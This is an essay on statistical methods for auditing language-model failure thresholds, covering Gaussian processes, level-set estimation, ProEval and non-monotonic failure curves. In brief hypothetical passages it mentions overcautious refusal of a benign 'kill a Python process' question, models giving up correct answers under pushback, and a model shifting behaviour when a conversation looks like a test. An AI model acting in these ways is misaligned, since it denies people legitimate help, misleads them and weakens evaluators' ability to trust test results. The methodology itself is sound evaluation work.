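Translation changes item difficulties much more. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 models, all under 20 billion parameters, on translated versions of MMLU and MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They aligned each language's difficulty scale with the English one using the items whose difficulty rank was most stable, so that items wouldn't count as changed just because everything was harder in that language. After this correction, 48.3% of MGSM items and 31.8% of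 MMLU items were significantly easier or harder than in English. For MMLU in Swahili, the figure was 69%. The average shifts were 1.14 logits for MGSM and 1.50 for MMLU.

Model rankings changed surprisingly little when items were selected using difficulties from another language. Dhar and colleagues selected half the items using difficulties from one language and ranked new models on those items in another. The correlation with the ranking on the full benchmark was 0.949 for MGSM and 0.877 for MMLU. Thresholds are more sensitive to shifts in item difficulty between languages. If an auditor used English difficulties for a 40-item MMLU test in another language, the shifts would add an error of about 0.3 logits to the estimated ability, even if they were independent and cancelled out on average. The randomness of the answers adds roughly as much error. If the shifts don't cancel on the chosen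 items, more queries won't remove the error.

Wording can affect a model's answers even within one language, and the parts of a prompt that seem least important may affect its answers most. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, asked 13 small open models to fill in personality questionnaires while playing an assigned character. They wrote five equivalent versions of the character description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options, and tested all 625 combinations. On a five-point scale, two equivalent prompts typically gave answers half a point to a full point apart. In most models, changing the instruction or replacing "1 to 5" with "A to E" changed the answers more than paraphrasing the item or the character description did. Personality questionnaires have no correct answers, so the effect on a test of ability could be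 smaller, but the contrast study found that wording mattered for a factual question too.

An auditor can keep the language, instruction and answer format fixed, but the threshold then holds only for those choices. Alternatively, the auditor can pick a wording at random for each query, but the resulting average curve may not describe any of the wordings. If a model gives in after two rounds of pushback under half the wordings and after six under the other half, its average failure rate is 50% at four rounds, although no wording has a threshold there. To find the wordings under which the model fails early, the auditor has to treat wording as a second factor and estimate a threshold for each version.

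## Failure boundaries along several dimensions

### From a threshold to a boundary

In the earlier example, a model that followed each formatting instruction 90% of the time was more likely than not to fail, by breaking at least one of them, when given seven. Suppose now that its reliability also depends on the length of the prompt, and that the 90% applies only at 64,000 tokens:

| Context length | Follows each instruction | Instructions at which failure passes 50% | Most instructions with failure below 20% |
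|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 98% | 35 | 11 |
| 8,000 tokens | 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 64,000 tokens | 90% | 7 | 2 |

If context length is plotted against the number of instructions, the failure boundary is a curve. Each limit on the failure rate has its own curve, like a contour line on a map. Adding a third factor, such as the number of earlier turns in the conversation, makes the boundary a surface.

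Varying one factor at a time can miss high failure rates that appear when factors combine. The model fails 20% of the time with 11 instructions in a short prompt and 10% of the time with one instruction in a 64,000-token prompt, but 69% of the time with 11 instructions in the long prompt.

The full grid from the first section, with eight levels per factor, covers such combinations but soon becomes too large as factors are added. In the last column, an adaptive search of 30 queries replaces the grid along one factor and is repeated at every setting of the other factors.

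| Factors | Combinations | Full grid, 20 queries each | Adaptive search along one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 160 | 30 |
| 2 | 64 | 1,280 | 240 |
| 3 | 512 | 10,240 | 1,920 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 81,920 | 15,360 |
| 8 | 16.8 million | 336 million | 63 million |

The adaptive search saves a factor of about five however many factors there are, which soon stops being enough.

### Predicting failure between the queried points

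Both designs treat each combination as a separate problem. But a model that often fails with 14 instructions at 8,000 tokens will probably fail about as often at 9,000. A *Gaussian process* uses this similarity. It is a probability distribution over curves or surfaces in which nearby points usually have similar heights. After each query, it predicts the failure probability for every combination of factors, including those the auditor hasn't tried, and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.

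In the version for yes-or-no answers, each point $x$ has a hidden score $f(x)$, and the model fails there with probability $\Phi(f(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The scores at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. A common choice for the covariance between two of them is

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of a single score, and the *length scale* $\ell$ sets how far an answer's influence reaches. Each factor can have its own length scale, which the program usually estimates from the answers.

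Suppose the scores start with mean 0 and variance 1, so the predicted failure probability is 50% everywhere, and the first query ends in a failure. The prediction then rises to 67% at that point, 65% half a length scale away, and only 52% two length scales away. A query at a neighboring point is therefore almost as informative as a repeat. Owen, Browder and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Adaptive nonparametric psychophysics* that experimenters almost never need to present exactly the same stimulus twice.

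QUEST+ also handles several factors, but it requires a formula for how one factor shifts the threshold along another. A Gaussian process estimates that relationship from the answers, if behavior changes smoothly.

### Choosing queries near the limit

An auditor who only needs the failure boundary can use *level-set estimation*, which concentrates queries near the boundary instead of measuring whether the model fails 70% or 90% of the time in a clearly unacceptable region. The program predicts the failure probability everywhere, finds the points that could be on either side of the acceptable limit, and queries one of them.

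One simple selection rule is the *straddle*, which Bryan and colleagues proposed in 2005. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, apply it to the response probability. Each candidate point gets the score

$$a(x) = 1.96\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x) - L|,$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted failure probability, $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of that prediction, and $L$ is the limit. The program queries the point with the highest score.

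Let the limit be 20%, and suppose the auditor has already made some queries and must choose between two points:

- At 8,000 tokens with four instructions, the predicted failure probability is 21%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The score is $1.96 \times 4 - 1 = 6.8$.
- At 32,000 tokens with four instructions, the prediction is 35%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The score is $1.96 \times 15 - 15 = 14.4$.

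The straddle picks the longer prompt. A point with a prediction of 70% and the same standard deviation of 15 would score −20.6. A negative score means the whole 95% range around the prediction is on one side of the limit.

A rule that picked the point most likely to be on the wrong side would choose the 8,000-token point instead. If the prediction errors are roughly normal, there is a 40% chance that this point is really below the limit, compared with 16% for the 32,000-token point. But the failure rate at 8,000 tokens is already known fairly well and is very close to 20%, so finding out which side it is on could take hundreds of queries. Bryan and colleagues compared several such rules and found that the straddle worked best.

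The multiplier 1.96 is a convention, and with a value below about 1.27, the auditor in the example would query the 8,000-token prompt instead. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces the constant with the square root of a random draw from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The auditor would then query the longer prompt about 44% of the time and the 8,000-token prompt in nearly all other cases.

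### Tests with two factors

Owen and colleagues tested level-set estimation on 26 simulated observers. Twenty-four came from hearing tests and combined four typical patterns of hearing in older people with six amounts of randomness in the answers. For these, the level was loudness and the second factor was pitch, which only shifted the psychometric function. The researchers invented the other two so that the second factor also changed the slope. Each simulation used 5 spread-out trials and then 145 adaptive ones to estimate the 75% threshold.

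They compared level-set estimation with two rules for learning the whole surface, one that queries where the response is most uncertain and one that maximizes expected information gain. Level-set estimation found the threshold curve most accurately, but its estimates far from the threshold were usually worse. In some cases it needed well under 50 trials to locate the curve as accurately as the information-gain rule did after 150. Requiring the response probability to rise with the level made little difference, possibly because the program could easily learn this from the answers.

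The paper reports that its method needed up to ten times fewer trials than earlier adaptive methods. Part of that saving came from replacing an earlier Gaussian-process model in which the second factor could only shift the curve. The researchers had to reimplement that model, and they think their choice of approximation made it perform worse than in the original work. Its poor performance was also mostly at the edges of the range. When the researchers measured errors only in the interior, the models performed much more similarly, although level-set estimation was still the best selection rule.

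The older model also did better in one group of tests, where the threshold hardly depended on pitch. If an auditor has good reason to think a second factor has a simple effect, a restrictive model can save queries. The simulations didn't include a staircase or QUEST repeated at each pitch, so they don't show how many queries a Gaussian process saves compared with those methods.

### More than two factors

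Letham and colleagues found that the straddle's advantage can disappear when there are many factors. They used one of Owen's two-factor problems and two synthetic problems, with six and eight factors. For a more realistic test, one of them judged 1,000 images that varied in eight ways, including contrast, size, brightness and position on the screen. The team then fitted a six-factor model to these judgments and used it as a simulated observer. They ran each selection rule 280 times and scored the accuracy and calibration of its map of the two sides of the boundary.

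With two factors, the straddle was among the best rules. With six or eight factors, and on the image task, it did no better than *quasi-random* queries, which are spread evenly over the whole range without using earlier answers, and on the eight-factor problem it did clearly worse. The rule that maximizes expected information about the whole surface also did worse than quasi-random queries on the problems with many factors.

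The straddle queried the edges of the range too often. A point at an edge has neighbors on only one side, so its prediction is especially uncertain, and the straddle favors uncertain points. But an answer there reveals little about the interior. Edges are also hard to avoid when there are many factors. With six, $1 - 0.9^6 = 47\%$ of randomly placed points are within 5% of the end of at least one range. One rule that scored each query only by what it would reveal about the queried point placed 99% of its queries near an edge.

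The rules that worked best consider what an answer would reveal about all the other points. Let $\pi_q$ be the probability that point $q$ is below the limit, and let $h$ be the entropy of a yes-no answer, as before. One of these rules picks the query with the largest value of

$$\text{gain}(x) = \sum_q h(\pi_q) - \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\sum_q h(\pi_q \mid y \text{ at } x)\Big].$$

This is again expected information gain, but about which side of the limit each point is on rather than about the exact failure probabilities. The sums run over 500 points spread across the range. Suppose a query at an edge would remove 0.10 bits of uncertainty at its own point and 0.02 at each of two neighbors, for a total of 0.14 bits. A query in the interior would remove 0.07 bits at its own point and 0.04 at each of six neighbors, for a total of 0.31, so the interior query is the better choice.

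Yes-or-no answers had made this calculation difficult because the updated Gaussian process has no exact formula. Letham and colleagues showed how to calculate the updated probabilities $\pi_q$ directly from the current model, and choosing a query generally took under a second.

They don't report how many queries this saves. For an auditor, their most useful result may be that quasi-random queries did well, which makes them a good baseline for any adaptive method when there are more than two or three factors. An adaptive method can also start with quasi-random queries with little loss in performance, since the best adaptive rules did about as well when the first 250 of 750 queries were quasi-random.

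### Abrupt boundaries

The smoothness that lets a Gaussian process learn from neighboring points becomes a problem when behavior changes suddenly. Suppose an application cuts off the beginning of any conversation longer than 8,000 tokens, along with the instructions in it. The model fails 5% of the time up to that length and 95% of the time beyond it. An auditor has measured both rates precisely, at 7,000 and 9,000 tokens, and uses a Gaussian process with a length scale of 2,000 tokens and a prior mean of 50%. It predicts a gradual rise in between:

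| Context length | True failure rate | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 tokens | 5% | 19% |
| 7,900 tokens | 5% | 43% |
| 8,500 tokens | 95% | 81% |

If the limit is 20%, the predicted boundary is at about 7,530 tokens, which is 470 too early. More queries near the jump would correct this, but they would also lower the estimated length scale. The program would then learn less from neighboring points everywhere, including in regions where behavior is smooth.

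*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) raises a further difficulty, which is that a boundary can exist even when no point equals the limit. In this example, the failure rate is not 20% at any length, yet there is an obvious boundary. The paper proposes labelling each point only as above or below the limit, without estimating the height of the surface, and fitting a support vector machine classifier to separate the two groups.

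The method also spreads new queries along the estimated boundary. Rules that always query the point nearest the estimated boundary tend to sample the same stretch repeatedly and can miss a second failure region. The method generally needed fewer queries than existing methods on both mathematical test functions and engineering simulations.

Those simulations give the same output every time, so one query is enough to label a point. A language model's answers are random, so the number of queries needed depends on how abruptly the failure rate changes at the boundary. If the rate is 5% on one side and 95% on the other, the majority of three answers gives the right label 99% of the time. If a point's true failure rate is 15% and the limit is 20%, a reliable label takes about 140 queries. Classification therefore works well for sharp boundaries, while a Gaussian process makes better use of the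 answers near gradual ones. A few dozen queries along a line across the suspected boundary would show whether it is sharp or gradual.

### Prompts without coordinates

Context length and number of instructions have natural units, but benchmark questions don't, so the auditor needs another way to tell which questions are close. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses the results of earlier models. If the same models fail two questions, ProEval treats the questions as close, whatever they are about. Unlike the difficulty scales described earlier, this doesn't put all questions in a single order.

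Suppose four earlier models have answered three questions. Models 1 and 2 failed questions A and B, while models 1 and 3 failed question C. Each question has a predicted failure probability of 50%. The covariance is 0.33 between A and B and zero between A and C. A new model now fails question A. If the variance of the noise in an answer is 0.1, the prediction for B becomes

$$0.5 + \frac{0.333}{0.333 + 0.1}\,(1 - 0.5) \approx 0.88,$$

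and the prediction for C stays at 0.5.

ProEval has separate rules for two of the audit goals in the first section. To estimate the average failure rate, it picks the question that most reduces the variance of that average. The reduction is

$$\frac{\bar{k}(x)^2}{k(x,x) + \sigma^2},$$

where $\bar{k}(x)$ is the average covariance between question $x$ and all the questions, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise. This is 0.028 for C and 0.015 for B, so ProEval asks C. To find failures, it considers only questions that seem likely enough to fail and picks the most uncertain of those. With a cutoff of 60%, only B qualifies.

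The variance doesn't depend on whether the model passed or failed, so the auditor can choose all the questions for the first goal in advance. This method isn't adaptive by the definition used so far. It needs fewer questions because it uses the earlier results and a well-chosen fixed list.

Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on up to nine benchmarks, each with 700 to 2,000 questions. On four of the benchmarks, ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer questions than the other methods to estimate Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate to within one percentage point, and often needed only one or two. These figures count questions until the estimate first comes that close to the true rate. An auditor doesn't know the true rate, so can't tell when this has happened.

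The errors at a fixed budget are more informative. These are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points, when each method could ask 1% of the questions:

| | Random questions, plain average | Random questions, earlier results | Chosen questions, earlier results | Chosen questions, text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine benchmarks | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 8.0 |
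| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| DICES (safety ratings) | 10.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 17.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the earlier results, even when the questions are random. Choosing the questions helps further on most benchmarks.

ProEval also found failures faster. On StrategyQA, the model failed on 46 to 48% of the questions ProEval picked, compared with 17% of random ones. On the math benchmark GSM8K, it failed on 28 to 30%, compared with 7%. ProEval then used Gemini 3 Pro to write new questions modeled on likely failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 21 to 31% of these math questions, compared with 7% of those written without guidance. The advantage was less consistent on StrategyQA-style questions, because unguided questions already had a 30% failure rate.

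Some of these failures may come from flawed questions. In one published example, the model has to split 85 jelly beans equally between two bowls, even though 85 is odd. Four authors checked 80 generated questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro got 10% of them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually got those wrong too, so they argue that the reported failure rates are too low rather than too high.

### When the new model is unlike the earlier ones

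The accuracy of ProEval's predictions depends on how closely the new model resembles the old ones. It groups models by which questions they answer correctly on other benchmarks and learns only from models in the new model's group. If the group has fewer than three models, it gives no estimate.

The results for Gemma 3 12B show why such a rule is necessary. The grouping marked this small model as an outlier, and when the researchers estimated its failure rate on GSM8K anyway, the error was 29.8 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for simple random sampling. Outliers don't always produce such large errors. Qwen3 32B was also an outlier, but its error on the same benchmark was 1.2 points, compared with 7.3 for random sampling.

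The formulas suggest a reason for the large error. If every earlier model passed a question, the question has zero variance and zero covariance with all the others. ProEval then predicts that the new model will pass it too, and no answer can change this prediction, even a failure on that question. Its selection rules also give the question no priority. GSM8K is easy for most of the models, so a weaker model probably fails many questions that ProEval counts as certain passes. The same problem would occur if a strong new model failed in a new way, and auditors particularly want to find such failures.

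The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't help here. It assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones, and it is informative only when there are more earlier models than questions. The experiments had at most 15 earlier models and at least 700 questions.

Grouping also requires the new model's results on other benchmarks, and the claimed savings don't count those queries. When no such results exist, ProEval uses all the earlier models and can't check whether they are suitable. This hardly mattered for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the average error rose only from 1.5 to 1.9 points. But an auditor testing a model like Gemma 3 12B would get a bad estimate without any warning. The auditor would detect an error as large as 30 points by also asking the model a few dozen random questions and comparing the plain average of the results with ProEval's estimate.

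### Similar text and similar behavior

If no other model has answered the questions, an auditor can measure how similar the questions are from their text. An *embedding model* turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. A Gaussian process can then use these lists as coordinates.

The last column of the table above shows how poorly this can work. With text similarity, ProEval had a larger average error than random sampling and did better on only two of the nine benchmarks. Training the embeddings on earlier results reduced the average error from 10.6 to 7.3 points, still slightly above that of random sampling. These are single runs, so the results for individual benchmarks are noisy.

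Similar texts can produce different behavior. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" have almost the same words, but an overcautious model might refuse only one of them. A model can also fail word problems about trains and recipes for the same reason, such as a mistake in long division. Paquin and Jain found that text explained only about 13% of the variation in question difficulty, which is consistent with these examples.

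Better embeddings help somewhat. With 50 questions from StrategyQA, the error ranged from 9.0 points for the weakest of four embedding models to 4.3 for the strongest. Huang and colleagues also tried adding the audited model's own reasoning to the embedding, since a model that fails on one question may also fail on others that lead it to similar reasoning. When they combined separate embeddings of the question and the reasoning, the error fell from 12.8 to 7.1 points on StrategyQA but rose from 8.0 to 10.4 on the law questions. This version requires running the model on a question before the program can place it on the map, so it is unsuitable when queries are scarce.

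An auditor can test whether an embedding is useful before relying on it. After about a hundred random queries, the program can try to predict each answer from the others. If those predictions are no better than guessing the average failure rate every time, distance in the embedding is a poor guide to the model's behavior. The prompts are then effectively unrelated cases, and a boundary drawn through them would be meaningless.

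## Does behavior change in only one direction as the level rises?

Binary search, staircases and QUEST all depend on *monotonicity*, the assumption that the response probability only rises, or only falls, as the level increases. If $P(x)$ is the probability that a model gives up a correct answer after $x$ rounds of pushback, monotonicity means $P(x) \le P(x')$ whenever $x < x'$. An auditor who sees a model fail at seven rounds can then look for the threshold below seven and ignore longer conversations.

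The search can go wrong in three ways:

- *The average curve has a peak or a dip.* Failures become more common up to some level and then rarer again, or the reverse, so the curve can cross the target probability more than once.
- *There is no identifiable threshold.* A model that gives way in 30% of conversations, however long they are, has a flat curve. This satisfies the definition of monotonicity but never reaches 50%. A curve that does cross 50% may be so shallow that the answers fit almost any threshold.
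- *Items at the same level behave very differently.* Suppose a model always fails half of the questions at some level and never fails the others. A failure rate of 50% then describes none of the questions, even if the average over questions rises steadily with the level.

### A staircase that starts beyond a peak

Imagine a model that gives up its answer more and more often over the first five rounds of pushback and then less often, perhaps because a long run of identical objections looks like a test:

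| Rounds of pushback | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 5% | 15% | 35% | 60% | 80% | 70% | 45% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The curve crosses 50% between three and four rounds and again between six and seven. Near the lower crossing, a simple staircase works as intended because it usually goes up from three rounds and down from five. But near the upper crossing, it usually goes down from six rounds and up from eight, so it moves away from the crossing on both sides.

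An auditor who starts at eight rounds will probably see the model hold out at eight, nine and ten. If ten is the longest conversation allowed, the staircase stays there, and the auditor reports that the model withstands ten rounds of pushback. This is true, but it leaves out that the model gives way in 80% of five-round conversations. With these probabilities, 91% of staircases that start at eight rounds reach ten before they reach five. Running the staircase longer hardly helps, because getting from ten rounds back down to five takes about 2,300 conversations on average.

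Some dips do less damage. Levitt's requirement that the curve move in one direction applies only to the levels that the experimenter tests, and a staircase aimed at 50% can work even if the curve dips within that range. If the failure rate rose to 90%, fell to 70% and rose again, the curve would cross 50% only once, and the staircase would still settle at the right level.

### Bayesian methods and observers with a peak

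Human depth perception is a real example of a peak. People judge depth from disparity, the small difference between the images in their two eyes. They see depth only between a minimum disparity and an upper limit, which can be as low as 480 seconds of arc. Researchers often discard such data. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that discarded 15% of pitch tests on people with cochlear implants and between 11% and 55% of simulated visual field tests.

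The researchers simulated observers who had to say which of two stimuli was closer. The threshold was the disparity that gave 75% correct answers, and it ranged from 5 to 1,960 arcseconds. Some observers improved steadily as the disparity increased. Others improved and then fell back toward 50% correct, and a third group answered at random. Each observer had 60, 90 or 120 trials, and they repeated every simulation 2,000 times.

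They compared six methods: constant stimuli, ZEST, Psi, psi-marginal, psi-grid (a version of Psi that rescales its grid of candidate thresholds during the test), and psi-marg-grid, which adds the rescaling to psi-marginal. Each method came in one version that assumed a steady rise and another with an extra parameter for how fast accuracy declines at large disparities. Bias in the table is the median error as a percentage of the true threshold:

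| | Bias, steady observers | Bias, observers with a peak | Random observers given a measurable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods that assume a steady rise | below 1%, except constant stimuli (above 3.5%) | above 4,000% | below 1.1% |
| Methods that allow a peak | below 5% | below 5% | 0.15–4% for psi-marginal, psi-marg-grid and ZEST; above 21% for the others |

The 4,000% bias is close to the worst result possible. Chopin and colleagues capped every estimate at 1,300 arcseconds, the level at which they count someone as blind to depth. A method that returned 1,300 for every observer would have had an average bias of about 4,400% over their range of thresholds. The methods must therefore have typically classed even observers with excellent depth vision as depth-blind. Doubling the number of trials from 60 to 120 made little difference.

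The assumed lapse rate of 1.75% helps to explain this. Someone who sees depth easily should make an error in 1.75% of trials, while someone who sees no depth makes one in 50%. A single wrong answer at a large disparity makes depth-blindness about 29 times as likely relative to a low threshold, and a right answer only halves that ratio, so it takes five right answers to cancel one wrong one. Past the peak, observers make far more than one error for every five right answers, so the estimate goes up. ZEST then tests still larger disparities, where the observer does even worse. In the pushback audit, long conversations in which the model recovers would have the same effect as these wrong answers, and the auditor would overestimate how much pressure the model can take.

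Allowing for a peak made little difference to the estimates when the observer didn't have one. With 120 trials, psi-marginal and psi-marg-grid had a bias below 0.5% for these observers whether or not they allowed a peak, and the middle half of their estimates covered about 15% of the threshold. With fewer trials, allowing a peak made the methods more likely to find a threshold for observers who were answering at random. This happened about 4% of the time at 60 trials, 1% at 90 and 0.15% at 120 for psi-marginal, psi-marg-grid and ZEST, but almost never for the versions that assumed a steady rise. The extra parameter probably makes it easier to fit a curve to a lucky run of answers. The method of constant stimuli did worst, finding a threshold for more than half of the random observers.

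An auditor shouldn't expect a bias as low as 5% with a real model, because the simulated observers followed exactly the formula the methods were fitting. A language model's behavior might decline differently or peak twice as the level rises. Chopin and colleagues also didn't simulate a simple staircase.

### Peaks and dips in language models

Several studies have found that language models do better at a nominally harder level. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, gave 13 models written descriptions of household scenes and asked questions at six levels. Level 0 asks for simple facts about objects, level 3 asks how the scene looks from another viewpoint, level 4 asks what has changed after a series of events, and level 5 asks for a structured map of the scene. All the models except the smallest, which did too badly at level 0 to be comparable, did much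 worse at level 3 and partly recovered at the higher levels. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% at level 0, 26% at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 71% at level 5.

People showed the same dip. In a small pilot, native speakers of eight languages got none of the level 3 questions right and about 41% of those at level 4. This suggests that the levels are in the wrong order, not that the models are behaving strangely. The levels are different kinds of task, and only level 5 gives partial credit. If level 3 came last, most of the dip would disappear.

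Human difficulty ratings can also put questions in the wrong order. *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) had three annotators rate 150 questions about the Arabic language and tested 35 models on them. The median accuracy was 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. Only 26 questions were hard, so the rise from 50% to 54% amounts to a single question. One model, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 73% on hard questions and 50% on medium ones, but one such result among 35 models isn't surprising. The best models declined modestly, from 76% on easy questions to 69% on hard ones.

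A model can also change its approach partway up the scale. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave models math problems in eight languages and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 4.5% of the easiest problems in Swahili but 35.7% at the next level up. Over the same step, the share of its reasoning that was in Swahili fell from 89.9% to 1.9%. In Telugu, its accuracy rose from 22.9% to 41.9% as it stopped reasoning in Telugu. Shafique and Marchisio think the model did better because it switched to a language it handles better. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by controlling the language at each level, and the easiest problems might depend more on understanding the wording. An auditor who records the language of the reasoning along with each answer would at least notice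 the switch.

For values, the evidence of a reversal is weaker. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models in 625 scenarios. The scenarios combined four kinds of pressure, such as economic stress and social norms, at five strengths each. For each of ten values, the researchers fitted the size of the shift from the model's neutral answers with the curve

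$$\text{shift} = |\chi|\,p - \gamma p^2,$$

where $p$ is the strength of the pressure, $\chi$ is the response to weak pressure and $\gamma$ is how strongly the curve bends. If $\gamma$ is positive, the shift is largest at $p = |\chi|/2\gamma$ and then shrinks. This curve explained more of the variation than a straight line for every value, by between 6 and 43 percentage points. Under strong pressure, the estimated effect turned negative for several values, including achievement and hedonism.

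However, a response that leveled off without reversing would also fit this curve better than a straight line, and the extra term can't make the fit to the same data worse. The curve also leaves out the direction of the shift. If a value fell steadily from slightly above the neutral answer to far below it, the size of the shift would still shrink and then grow.

An experiment in which the level was a simple count gives cleaner evidence of a peak. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked models for a judgment on a moral dilemma, then showed them arguments from three other copies of the same model, with zero to three of the copies disagreeing. Three of the seven models became most confident in their first answer when two copies disagreed and one agreed. GPT-4o's probability of giving that answer rose by 0.13 with no opponents and by 0.27 with two, but fell by 0.15 with three. Phi-4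 lost confidence with every added opponent. A search for the number of opponents that makes GPT-4o less confident would still give the right result, because the change in probability crosses zero only once, between two and three opponents.

By contrast, accuracy falls steadily as sentences become more complex, at least for models that answer without extended reasoning. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" is level 1, and each further level adds a clause, up to level 6. The accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 fell almost in a straight line, from about 80% at level 1 to between 24 and 52% at level 6. Every level uses the same types of question, so little changes except the nesting and the sentence length.

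The pattern was less regular when Claude could reason before answering. These are its scores on questions of medium difficulty about sentences with plausible meanings:

| Level of nesting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without extended reasoning | 96% | 74% | 60% | 64% | 58% | 56% |
| With extended reasoning | 94% | 75% | 84% | 93% | 92% | 84% |

The score at level 2 comes from 180 questions, so the dip with reasoning is probably too large to be chance, although the model answered each question only once in this mode. An auditor who finds that a scale is monotonic for a model in one mode therefore still has to check the other. In general, a scale seems safer to treat as monotonic when each level adds more of the same thing than when the task changes from one level to the next.

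### Thresholds that can't be located

Wang and Koch also looked for a threshold in how far a model will move from its own moral judgment. Eight models rated dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for a position on the other side, up to six points away. Most models moved readily toward nearby positions and hardly at all toward distant ones. Wang and Koch fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and repeated the fit on 1,000 resampled sets of dilemmas:

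| Model | Breakpoint (points away) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.4–4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 | 3.0–4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 2.2–4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.5 | 3.2–4.9 |
| Phi-4 | 2.3 | 2.0–4.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 4.5 | 1.2–5.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.1 | 1.2–5.4 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | fit failed | 2.0–5.1 |

They consider the threshold well identified in every model except Qwen-2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max. But Phi-4's threshold is less certain than this implies, because its interval covers more than half of the scale.

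For Qwen-2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, a single straight line described the results at least as well as two. A shortage of queries isn't the main problem, since each model had between 220 and 288 trials. If these two models' behavior really changes gradually, more queries would measure the slope more precisely but wouldn't reveal a breakpoint. An auditor could still define a threshold as the distance at which the model moves with some fixed probability, but the model's behavior wouldn't change abruptly there.

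DeepSeek-V3.2 has a narrow interval, but its curve rises and then falls between three and five points. Its probability of choosing the suggested position rose by 0.12 when that position was three points away, 0.16 at four and 0.08 at five. The breakpoint of 3.5 is therefore close to a peak, not the point where the model starts to resist. The mix of dilemmas also changes with distance. A nearby position on the other side exists only if the model's own answer is close to the middle, so the shortest distances leave out dilemmas on which the model has an extreme view.

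On 17 factual questions, Qwen-3.7-Max didn't move toward the wrong answer at any distance. A Bayesian method would still return a threshold for these questions, since its posterior always has a mean, but that threshold would mostly reflect the prior and the ends of the scale.

### Easy questions that models fail

A scale can work well on average even if it predicts little about individual items. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) had seven models play 58 rounds of the New York Times Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters. They measured each word's difficulty by the share of 10,000 human players who missed it. On average, the models found easier words more often. GPT-5-mini was 2.5 times as likely to find a word from the easiest quarter as one from the hardest quarter, and the smallest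 Qwen3 model was 19 times as likely.

Between 83 and 91% of people found "data", "loll" and "acai", but the models missed these words 94 to 98% of the time across 39 model settings. The rank correlation between human and model difficulty was only 0.28 to 0.42. This means that if two words are picked at random, the one people find harder is also harder for the model roughly 60 to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An auditor who tested only one easy word would place the threshold far too low if that word was "loll", and would not discover the failure on "loll" if it was any other word.

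*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of elementary tasks, at the bottom of the difficulty scale, that people would expect a model to get right every time. Models from several companies fail some questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail because they lack an ability or because they use it inconsistently. They are concerned with automated workflows and critical tasks, where people can use a model only if they are confident that it won't fail.

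Testing each question once doesn't distinguish these two explanations. Suppose a model answers 97 of 100 easy questions correctly on a single try. If it can't answer the other three and always gets the rest right, it will get the same 97 right on every further try. If it fails each question at random 3% of the time, it will get only about 74 of the 100 right ten times in a row. A model's score on single tries can therefore be much higher than the share of questions it answers consistently.

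These failures don't by themselves violate monotonicity. A curve that starts at a 3% failure rate for easy questions and rises from there is still monotonic, and the guess rate in the psychometric function accounts for this case. But a threshold search can miss these failures if it makes few queries at the easy end. If 3% of tries fail there, an auditor who makes five queries has an 86% chance of seeing no failure.

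### Remedies and what they miss

Before starting an adaptive search, the auditor can run a coarse scan, for example ten queries at each of eight levels. In the made-up model with a peak, the scan would show a clear drop, from about eight failures in ten conversations at five rounds to about two in ten at eight rounds. But its 80 queries are more than many complete threshold searches use, and they detect only large reversals. To reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 60% to 45%, the auditor needs about 170 queries at each of the two levels. A scan can also miss failures confined to a narrow range. With eight evenly spaced tests on a scale of 1,000 prompt lengths, it has a 65% chance of missing a range 50 lengths wide.

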